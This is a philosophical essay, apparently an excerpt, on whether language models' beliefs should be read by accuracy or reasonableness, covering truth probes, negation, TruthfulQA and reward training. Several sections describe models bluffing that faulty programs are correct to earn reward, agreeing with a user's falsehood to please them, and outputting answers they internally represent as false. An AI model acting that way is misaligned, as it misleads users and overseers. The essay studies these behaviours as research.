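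In the second study, a hundred British participants predicted what someone else *would* think. They rated Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, at 31 out of 100 for expertise and 24 for trustworthiness, and expected a staunch supporter to rate him at 77 and 76. When told that Sunak backed a new economic policy, they rated its merits at 51 and expected the supporter to rate them at 81. A Bayesian model that used the two sets of starting opinions predicted 47 and 72. The results for Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, were similar.

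Participants therefore did not attribute their own opinion of the policy to the supporter, though they presumably thought it closer to the truth. They seem to have applied the same method to two different starting points, much as Lewis recommends. But they could have reached the same answer by assuming that supporters like whatever their leader proposes. They also attributed a high opinion of Sunak to the supporter without being told the supporter's evidence for it.

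### When people reason badly

Baker and colleagues left out five of their 78 animations because the student's behaviour in them was not consistent with rational agency. Those would have been useful for finding out what people do when someone seems unreasonable. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, argue that presuming rationality can hide systematic bad reasoning. They distinguish five degrees of charity:

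1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour in advance the interpretation on which they are irrational.
3. Call people irrational only if you have an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing instead of reasoning well.
4. Call people irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call people irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett defend the third. They think the first two are too weak to be useful and the last two prevent us from discovering how people think.

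One of their examples concerns two hospitals, with about 15 and 45 births a day. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days at the smaller hospital and about 7% at the larger. People tend to say that unusual proportions of boys are equally likely at both. An interpreter who accepts the fifth principle must suppose that they misunderstood the question or had some hidden reason for their answer. The third principle doesn't let her attribute just any mistake, but it lets her conclude that they believe what they said, because psychologists have found that people often ignore sample size.

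Thagard and Nisbett also object to presuming truth. Davidson claimed that people are generally right about the mental causes of their actions, because interpreters interpret them in a way that makes them right. But experiments show that people often misidentify the causes of their own emotions and actions. Thagard and Nisbett are less fair to Dennett, whom they accuse of assuming that beliefs are true. In the sentence they quote, Dennett mentions only the beliefs a subject ought to have, given such things as its biography, and these can be false.

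David Henderson goes further with his principle of explicability, under which interpreters should attribute whatever psychology and sociology would lead them to expect. As Toadvine explains in *Hermeneutics and the Principle of Explicability*, Henderson uses charity only to produce a first translation, then relies on it less and less. On this view, surprisingly good reasoning needs explaining as much as surprisingly bad reasoning does. This is the version of the reasonableness standard based on what people *would* believe, with scientific findings in place of common sense.

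People may ordinarily use the standard of reasonableness on one another. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan well when walking to get food, but that we may expect the same rationality of them in settings where they lack it. This would explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so striking. If they are right, we ordinarily presume that people are rational, but it would be a mistake to rely on that presumption when attributing beliefs about hospital births.

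### A coin that would separate the standards

A better experiment would use a question for which the true answer, the well-reasoned answer and the typical answer all differ. Suppose participants know that a coin is weighted to land heads 80% of the time. A reliable friend has told Mira that the coin is fair, and she has just seen it land heads four times in a row. The experimenter then asks participants how likely Mira thinks heads is on the next toss.

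An interpreter who wants Mira's belief to be true will say she puts the chance of heads at 80%. One who asks what she should believe will say slightly more than 50%, since four heads give her only a weak reason to doubt her friend. One who expects her to make the common mistake of thinking tails is due will say less than 50%. Williamson's knowledge standard doesn't by itself determine which answer is right, just as it didn't in the traveller's case.

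The experimenter would have to look at individual answers, since an average of 50% could come from half the participants saying 80% and the other half 20%. Comparing these answers with those of a second group, who have heard only what Mira has heard, would show how far knowing the truth changes the answer. To find out whether participants who said 80% were applying a standard or making a mistake, the experimenter could then remind the first group that Mira knows nothing about the weighting and let them revise. Participants who had merely forgotten whose view they were taking would change their answer, whereas those who preferred true attributions would have no reason to.

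## Why accuracy is preferred for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein make the fullest case for using accuracy as the standard for language models. They ask when we should count a pattern in a model's activations, read by a probe, as belief-like. They give four criteria, which a pattern can meet to different degrees. Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on topics where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires the readings to be consistent, to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and to extend to compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the pattern, as one relies on a belief, to produce its text.

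### Why not reasonableness?

Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness might be the more appealing standard philosophically. We control a model's training data and prompts, so we could, like Descartes's demon, trick it into terrible beliefs even if it drew sensible conclusions from what we showed it. They also note that Lewis's principle of charity is closer to reasonableness than to accuracy.

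They reject reasonableness because they think it is less useful to interpreters. We can look up whether a claim is true, but it is much harder to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also think reasonable beliefs explain less, because true beliefs lead to success. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for a model trained on specially curated or synthetic data.

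The point about testing is good. The traveller's evidence about her train was a single sheet of paper, so anyone who reads it can see what she should believe, but nobody can read everything that went into a large language model. This is a reason to prefer accuracy as a method, but it does not show that a model's beliefs are whatever we would attribute to it using the accuracy standard. Herrmann and Levinstein would probably agree, since they say they chose their criteria partly for practical reasons.

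The point about success is a less convincing argument against reasonableness, even if experiments show that true beliefs explain what models do well, because interpreters also want to explain failures. A false belief can do that, just as the traveller's false belief explains why she misses her train. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine companies using language models to interview job candidates, where we would especially want to know about the model's mistaken beliefs. They accept this and describe accuracy as a starting point, saying that researchers should first find a reliable way to identify true beliefs and then extend it to systematically false ones.

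### Choosing the test questions

The accuracy criterion applies only to suitable topics, since nobody expects a model to be right about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where we would start with whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and leave monetary policy until later. For a language model, they want statements that we already know to be true or false, and on which we are highly confident the model "will or should have true beliefs" given its training data. This excludes free will, string theory and whether most people benefit from multivitamins.

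The requirement about training data sounds a lot like the reasonableness standard. Suppose the training text supports the truth on 90 of 100 statements, but mostly repeats a popular misconception on the other ten. One probe labels every statement correctly, and another labels those ten to match the misconceptions.

| | 90 ordinary statements | 10 misconceptions | Accuracy on all 100 | Accuracy on the 90 |
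|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | all correct | all correct | 100% | 100% |
| Probe B | all correct | all wrong | 90% | 100% |

If we test the probes for accuracy on all 100 statements, we will prefer probe A. But if the model has absorbed the misconceptions, probe B is a better guide to what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein would leave out the ten misconceptions, so the probes would tie. This stops the accuracy criterion from favouring the wrong probe, but only because we have asked what the training would lead the model to believe. In a footnote, they also allow researchers to use statements about which they strongly suspect the model has false beliefs. Researchers should credit probe B on those statements, but they would then be applying the reasonableness standard.

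A defender of accuracy can't avoid mentioning training just by choosing statements about well-established facts, because some of those facts are obscure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but a model may never have come across Bissau. They argue that if researchers assume the model shares their labels, a probe may reflect those labels instead of the model's own view.

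A better defence is that choosing statements for the test set requires only easy judgements about what is reasonable. We can be confident that a model trained on most of the internet should believe that Paris is in France, even if we don't know which falsehoods it should believe. Herrmann and Levinstein can therefore consistently use reasonableness to choose the test set while holding that that standard is too hard to apply in general.

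Easy truths then serve as fixed points, as in Elliott's comparison with temperature. Once we use them to find a model's belief-like pattern, a probe can read false beliefs from it as well as true ones. If the training data included the misprinted timetable, the probe might show that the model believes the train leaves at 21:40. The criterion is therefore much weaker than Wilson's rule of making as many statements true as possible, and closer to Quine's advice to save the obvious.

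Some evidence suggests that probes can work this way. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes probes trained on ready-made true and false statements and then applied to the models' own answers. The probes' readings sometimes differed from the truth, but they helped to predict when a model would take back an answer. The probes seem to have found something like the models' own beliefs, including mistaken ones.

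It can also be reasonable to have no opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing probes on claims such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", about which a model could not reasonably be sure. Accuracy can't be the reason for this test, because the claim is either true or false, so the most accurate credence is 1 or 0. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried something similar with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". In 16 models, they found that probes trained only to separate true from false often confidently classified such statements as one or the other, even with a procedure that let them abstain. Their own probe, which has a third category for statements that the model has no basis for judging, was more accurate and worked better on new subjects. Because the names were invented, it was easy to judge that the training supported neither answer,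 and using that judgement produced a better probe.

### The trouble with "not"

Herrmann and Levinstein do not think accuracy is enough by itself, and their main evidence comes from probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell developed in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell used plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and Herrmann and Levinstein added negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, where guessing would give 50%, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated statements.

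A probe could do so well and then so badly if it detected only whether a city and a country go together.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and country go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

This probe would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one.

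Later research has found probes that behave this way, but only in some layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on plain statements about cities at each layer of a 32-layer Llama model. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random true statement than to a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, while those from the middle layers did well.

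One can explain this using a description of the activations that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

h = μ + τg + τpq

where μ is the average for statements of that kind. The direction g separates true from false however the statement is worded. The direction q also separates them, but it points one way for plain statements and the opposite way for negated ones. True and false plain statements therefore differ along g + q, and a simple probe trained on them will use w = g + q. True and false negated statements differ along g − q, so how well the probe separates them depends on

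w·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

The probe classifies negated statements backwards if q is larger than g, performs at chance if they are the same size, and classifies them correctly if g is larger. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers g explained more than q. Herrmann and Levinstein's result of 40% to 60% is what one would expect if g and q were about equal, though the models they studied were older.

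*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Herrmann and Levinstein's conclusion and suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It compares models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, but counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard because 0.5 is chance level. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a stronger result for Qwen3-32B. A direction fitted to both plain and negated statements separated true from false perfectly within each kind. Across 15 models, such directions scored between 0.94 and 1 on new statements. But when the threshold was set to accept only 1% of false statements, they typically identified only half of the true ones.

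Negation is therefore no longer much of an obstacle if researchers choose a suitable layer and train the probe on both affirmative and negated statements. Probes still have trouble with other kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on such claims scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. They also found that asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, could greatly change the direction a probe found. Both results count against uniformity, at least in models of up to 9 billion parameters, the largest they tested.

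A pattern can also be accurate without the model using it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions. In every model, probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly, but several of the pretrained models gave answers that did not reflect it. Fine-tuning fixed this, which fits Hofweber and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning can turn a representation of the world into a belief. But when Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, fine-tuning made their answers worse on average, even though probes could tell the two apart well.

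### Properties that coincide with truth

A probe can also confuse truth with properties other than "goes together". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to use settled, unambiguous facts, and that on any such set many other properties coincide with truth. For example, the true statements will also be the ones that are true and easy to verify online, that most Westerners believe, or that scientists accept. Negated statements separate truth from "goes together", but it is much harder to separate truth from these other properties, because a true statement that hardly anyone believes is unlikely to appear on a list of settled facts.

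Requiring coherence doesn't solve the problem. If most Westerners believe that Paris is in France, most of them also reject the claim that it isn't, so a probe for what most Westerners believe would give fairly coherent readings. Herrmann and Levinstein use this point to explain why a coherence-based method by Collin Burns and colleagues was also fragile.

What most people believe is often what a model's training text supports, and this matters for the choice between accuracy and reasonableness. A probe for truth and a probe for what the text supports will give the same readings on a test set of settled facts. To tell them apart, we need to test them on statements where the truth differs from what the text supports.

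Historical mistakes are one source of such statements. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a Llama model to play historical characters and used a probe to test it on falsehoods the characters would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, these old mistakes scored 0.43, while truths that people of the time would also have accepted scored 0.86. Training had raised the score of the old mistakes by only 0.05, so they must already have scored well above ordinary falsehoods. The probe may respond partly to whether people have believed a claim, but the old mistakes may simply be less obviously false than the statements used to set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence, or how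 likely a statement is to appear in text.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world and facts about stories, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A probe for what the text supports should accept the Frodo statement, while a probe for what is literally true should reject it, since Frodo never existed. However, readers naturally take the statement to be about the story, and it is true of the story.

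Ying and colleagues also separated truth from what a user expects. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user would expect false statements, and they counted true statements as lies. A probe that tracked only truth should score close to 0 on this test, while one that tracked the user's expectations should score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so they were apparently tracking neither. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement did well on each of them. But it cannot be tracking truth alone, because it has to classify true statements as honest in most settings and as lies in this one.

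In the same experiments, uniformity conflicted with use. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the direction that worked for every kind of truth, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth improved its answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had more success with general directions. When they pushed along the "true" direction of their own probe, which had transferred best to new subjects, the effect on the probability of correct words differed from the effect on random ones. It is still unclear whether large models have a single pattern that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria well.

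Even with all four criteria, we may be unable to tell whether a pattern tracks truth or what the training text supports. Either kind of pattern could be coherent, work across subjects and guide what the model writes. The two differ only where the text supports something false, and a test set chosen for accuracy leaves those topics out. Researchers would have to look for such topics or create them, for example by implanting false claims.

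### Chalmers, Goldstein and Levinstein

Chalmers chooses neither standard. He wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's goals, judgements and credences. He discusses Lewis's and Davidson's versions of radical interpretation, but appeals to principles about information and use instead of a principle of charity. According to information principles, an internal state represents whatever it correlates with under suitable conditions, perhaps those of training. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two.

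We face the same choice between truth and what the evidence supports when we apply an information principle. Suppose some state is active whenever the training text supports a claim. Since the text is mostly right, the state also correlates with the claim's truth. An information principle needs a further condition to determine whether the state represents the claim's truth or the text's support for it.

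One of Chalmers's examples of successful probing avoids this difficulty. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then use probes to determine from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the network produced moves that suited that board. A complete list of moves determines the position, so the network's evidence always supports the truth about the board. Chalmers points out that researchers need to know the truth to train a probe, and that this is much harder in realistic cases than in games.

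He takes a consistently wrong answer as evidence that the model has a false belief. If the answer changes with the wording of the question, he thinks the model may have no stable belief, much as people can be somewhere between believing something and not believing it. He does not ask whether the false belief would be reasonable given the model's training. He suggests that predicting text well may require generally true beliefs about the world, which is similar to Herrmann and Levinstein's argument from success.

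Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also leave the choice open. On interpretationism, one of the two theories of belief they consider, a system's beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, tries to open a file by its old name just after someone has renamed it. This would help with its task only if the file still had that name, so on this theory the agent believes that it does. We can attribute this false belief without asking whether it is reasonable. But the agent might know about the new name and want to see an error message, just as the traveller might want to miss her train, so the theory still needs a further standard.

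According to representationalism, a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right role in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this theory is easier to apply to language models, because we can examine the models' internal states directly. They consider whether a model must also mark sentences as true or false and use those marks in deciding what to write, but they don't fully answer this question.

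They are more worried that a model's answers change too easily for it to have beliefs. One response they consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. If each conversation has its own agent, this one may believe that the capital is Sydney. If the model is only trying to please, it may still believe that the capital is Canberra. Both standards favour Canberra, because it is the correct answer and one person's word is poor evidence against everything the model has read. The standards would give different results if the traveller wrongly told the model that her last train leaves at 21:40. The model would have no reason to doubt her, so believing her would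 be reasonable but inaccurate.

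## Do true beliefs explain a model's success?

Herrmann and Levinstein look for true beliefs in language models partly because they think such beliefs help explain the models' success. Whether they are right depends on what a model succeeds at. To catch her train, the traveller needs to know when it really leaves. But if she bets on what the other passengers will say when asked about the last train, and they have all read the same misprinted timetable, she will win by betting on 21:40. Pretraining is like the bet, since a model succeeds at it by predicting what people write, true or false.

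### The cost of contradicting the text

Suppose that 70% of the texts that discuss cracking your knuckles say that it causes arthritis, which is false, and that the other 30% say that it does no harm. A model gives probability x to the false answer and 1 − x to the true one. In pretraining, its cost for each text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what that text says, measured in units called nats. Its average cost is therefore

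−0.7 ln x − 0.3 ln(1 − x)

If the model gives the false answer probability 0.7, its average loss is about 0.61 nats. If it gives the false answer only 0.05, its loss is about 3 nats on each text that contains the misconception and almost zero on the others, for an average of about 2.11. The average loss is lowest when x is 0.7. The Brier score has the same property, which is why the traveller gets her best expected score by announcing her real credence. But the model's score depends on the content of the next text, not on what happens to people's knuckles.

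*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov 2026) tested whether truth has an advantage of its own because truths fit together and mistakes often don't. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and measured how a model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. A model with 86 million weights gave it 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when they all followed one consistent false rule. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast, though with a smaller advantage for truth over random errors. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, by 60 to 40 or 80 to 20, the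 model preferred the false solution in 72% and 90% of pairs respectively.

Popular misconceptions are more like the consistent rule, since nearly everyone who is wrong about knuckles is wrong in the same way, while misremembered dates are more like the random errors. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and found that the truth had a slight advantage over one false rule, for reasons that remain unclear. But these results give little support to the idea that predicting text favours truth as such.

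### Representing both the truth and the error

The natural reply is that a model's output probabilities are not its beliefs. A pollster can predict that 70% of people will say knuckle cracking causes arthritis without believing it herself. A model could likewise represent both the truth and what people say, and use each where it helps with prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, but humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce.

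Training a model to predict text can lead it to distinguish what is true from what most texts say. Suppose three-quarters of the texts about knuckles come from chat forums, where 90% give the false answer, and a quarter come from medical sites, where 10% do. Overall, 70% give the false answer. A model that cannot tell the sources apart has an average loss of 0.61 nats, whereas one that can has an average loss of only 0.33. For a single question, the model only needs to learn what each kind of source says. Over thousands of questions, it would help to learn that medical sites mostly give true answers, because the model could then predict their answers to new questions whenever it could work out the truth.

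*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a mechanism of this sort, in which a model groups sources with common features into "personas" and uses these to distinguish true statements from false ones. However, the model needs to represent what medical sites say in order to predict their text. A model that represented the truth instead would do worse at predicting careful sources when they share a mistake, as physicists once did about the ether. The reply therefore shows that a text predictor could have true beliefs about knuckles, but not that its success depends on true beliefs where the best available texts are wrong.

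### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first to measure how often models repeat popular errors. It distinguishes two kinds of false answer. A model gives the first kind because it has not learned a task well enough. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152643 when asked to multiply 1241 by 123. The second kind, called an imitative falsehood, is likely given the training text, so better learning should make it more common.

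TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested many candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the ones it consistently got right. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

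Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck. To check whether the wording of the questions caused this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on these versions. So on questions about misconceptions, the models that were better at predicting text gave more false answers.

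This is good evidence that a model can succeed at pretraining without saying what is true. It is weaker evidence about belief, and Lin and colleagues note how hard it would be to decide whether a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give. Telling GPT-3 to be careful made it more truthful but made little difference to how many of its answers were both true and informative. This suggests that the instructions mostly made its answers non-committal and did not bring out truths it had been withholding.

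It is hard to say how well today's best models avoid imitated falsehoods, because the test has become less reliable. *Truth Neurons* (2025) cites a calculation that a simple set of rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. In a revised version, the model chooses between one true and one false answer. *DISCO* (2025) describes this version as having 791 questions, with outdated ones removed. But *Judging by the Cover* (2026) finds that features such as length and hedging still help give away the right answer, and offers a cleaned set of 476 questions. Many models may also have been trained on the test, since *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of it online.

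A model can fail newer tests of factual knowledge just by not knowing something, so its scores on them don't measure how often it repeats a popular error. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.8% when answering from memory, though both companies have since replaced these models.

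### Alice and Bob

Researchers can test whether a model can represent the truth while giving false answers by training it to give false answers and examining its internals. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In one task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 47 = 88. They made 96 "quirky" models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

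Mallen and colleagues then trained probes using only prompts that contained "Alice". In these prompts the correct answer is also the model's answer, so a probe could learn to detect either. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts shows which it has learned. In the middle layers, probes mostly continued to indicate the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's answers and one that detects the correct answer in Alice's prompts. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead.

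These experiments show that a model can output one answer while representing another, but they are weaker evidence that true beliefs explain its success. Bob judges whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere by whether it is east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north. To answer for Bob, the model needs the true belief that Sydney is in the east, but not the true belief that it is in the south. Yet probes could read the hemisphere about as well as they could read anything else. The model presumably represented it because it also had to answer for Alice. Bob's sums are different because the model probably has to work out the right total to recognise one that is wrong in his way.

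Later experiments have left Alice out. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model only on wrong answers in maths, trivia, cooking or sport. The model then wrote wrong answers to new questions, but when it had to choose between a true answer and a false one, it still gave the true one more probability. The probe results were less clear, because the more wrong the training answers were, the less well the probe could distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. It seems that a true belief can survive, perhaps in a weakened form, in a model whose latest training does not reward that belief. So finding a true belief does not show that it contributes to what the model currently does well.

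The training also affects how far a false role changes a model's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues had a Llama model, playing a historical character, assert the character's false beliefs, then told it that many experts disagreed. After ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character, the model stood by those claims 14% of the time. A longer procedure first trained it to follow a written account of the character's outlook, then to describe itself in character. After that, it stood by the claims 62% of the time, and the probe's scores for them rose somewhat further. The model seems to have been acting after the ordinary fine-tuning, but the longer procedure may have begun to change its beliefs.

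*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, and tests whether probes can recover that belief during role-play. But the test excludes every question the assistant gets wrong, so it cannot show whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's belief. A test set of settled facts has the same limitation.

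### Training with an answer key

Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, which changes the argument. In the usual method, as described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model reasons its way to a final answer and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely. If a checker graded the question about knuckles, the model would no longer gain by matching the texts.

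| Probability of the false answer | Average cost when predicting text (nats) | Average reward from a correct checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 2.11 | 0.95 |

The best policy for predicting text gets a reward of only 0.30, and the policy that gets 0.95 is by far the worst at predicting text. True beliefs plausibly explain the success of a model with enough reward-based training. But this training rewards whatever agrees with the answer key. If the key listed "knuckle cracking causes arthritis" as correct, the model would learn to say so. Ratings by people have the same weakness, because a rater who believes the myth may mark down a true answer.

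A checker may also leave some answers unchecked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it reports a bug, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. No test can confirm that a program is correct, so that verdict may have to be rewarded without proof. Suppose the model can find a failing input for 70% of faulty programs. If a confirmed bug earns 1 point and the verdict "correct" always earns 0.8, then on a faulty program the model averages 0.7 points for honestly reporting a bug and 0.8 for bluffing that the program is correct.

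Bottman and Oblomkov found that this comparison predicts fairly well what a model learns. When honesty earned more reward at the start, no model ended up bluffing on nearly everything. In six of their seven set-ups, they found a reward level at which every model ended up doing so. A model could recover if honesty earned only slightly less than bluffing, because practice made it better at proving its honest answers. Too large a reward for honesty caused the opposite problem. When it was three times the reward for bluffing, two models called about half of the correct programs faulty.

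They also examined ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on a logic task, where the model must say whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. A probe fitted before the training still ranked conclusions that followed above those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth. The ranking supports this, but the scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff the probe classified 55 to 98% of the conclusions that didn't follow as following, in agreement with the models' false answers. The models had clearly kept the information, but it is less clear that they still believed the truth.

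A right answer does not guarantee that the beliefs behind it are true either. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, argue that rewarding only the final answer encourages overconfidence and spurious reasoning, and so increases hallucinations (statements the model makes up). *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that reasoning models trained this way can introduce factual errors while explaining themselves fluently and confidently. *TruthRL* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations in models of every size it tested when the reward also covers truthfulness, but finds that the quality of the checker matters as much as the design of the reward. Many topics have no good checker. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) credits checkable rewards with large gains in maths and coding, but says that fixed rules for marking answers do not extend to complex tasks.

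### Where the argument applies

The argument from success is therefore good for a model trained extensively with a reliable checker, on the kinds of question the checker marked. It also applies to an agent whose task goes wrong if it is mistaken, such as a coding agent that looks for a file under its old name. For a model with only pretraining, the argument has some force on topics where most texts are right, or where the mistaken ones disagree with each other. It has very little force on popular misconceptions, or on questions of history and politics that no checker has marked.

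Even when true beliefs help people succeed, the reasonableness of those beliefs may explain much of the success. Suppose that a hundred travellers rely on printed timetables, two of which contain misprints. Ninety-eight people catch their trains, each because she has a true belief about when it leaves. But all hundred formed their beliefs in the same way. They reasonably trusted what they read, and timetables are usually right, which explains both why so many succeeded and why two did not. This is also a better guide to how they will do next week. Herrmann and Levinstein are right that a merely reasonable belief doesn't get anyone to the platform on time. But reasonable beliefs based on good evidence are usually true, so true beliefs and reasonable ones are not rival explanations of most successes. In maths, a belief can hardly be reasonable without being true, since whatever follows from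 true premises is true.

Evidence against the argument would have to come from questions on which the two differ. Suppose researchers found a pattern in a model that was coherent, worked across subjects and guided what it wrote, but marked the claim about arthritis as true. If changing that mark to false made the model worse at predicting what people write about knuckles, a false belief would have been helping it succeed. This would not be very surprising in a model with only pretraining. It would damage the argument more if a model trained with a reliable checker gave the right answer while the pattern marked that answer as false, and still gave it after researchers changed the mark.

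Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that the pattern in the second model is not a belief, because they see no point in calling a representation a belief if its errors make no difference to performance. That seems fair if the pattern never affects what the model writes. But if it still guided the model's writing when nobody was checking the answers, it would be hard to deny that the model had a false belief, and something else would have to explain its success with the checker.

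## Can we tell what training data should lead a model to believe?

One of Herrmann and Levinstein's objections to the reasonableness standard was that it is too hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. The internet contains both popular errors and their corrections, so even someone who knew all of it might be unsure what a sensible reader would conclude.

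It is easier to tell what a model should believe if its training data stops at an early date. Someone who had read only English text from before 1931 ought to believe that nobody has run a mile in under four minutes, which was true until 1954. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Nobody could read all of this either, since it would take more than 4,000 years at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. But we need only the text's cutoff date and a little sporting history to know what the text supports believing about the mile.

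### One method, two bodies of evidence

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web. talkie-lm, the project's download page, offers it for controlled comparisons, since it has the same architecture as Talkie and used the same amount of computation. The pair comes close to meeting Lewis's condition that interpreter and subject share an inductive method. If M is the training procedure, then

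M(web text) ≈ the twin's beliefs

M(text from before 1931) ≈ Talkie's beliefs

Lewis had to pretend that Karl's method was the same as ours, whereas Levine and colleagues chose a method and used it twice. Training is partly random, so two models might form different beliefs from the same text, but some evidence suggests that this matters little. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model twice on Chinese texts selected as written before 1840. Liu then measured how well each copy predicted the text of histories covering more than five centuries, and the two results were within 3% of each other in every decade.

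Comparing Talkie with its twin can therefore show how much of their difference comes from their evidence. But as with Karl, the method they share may be unreasonable, so we still have to judge what the old texts support.

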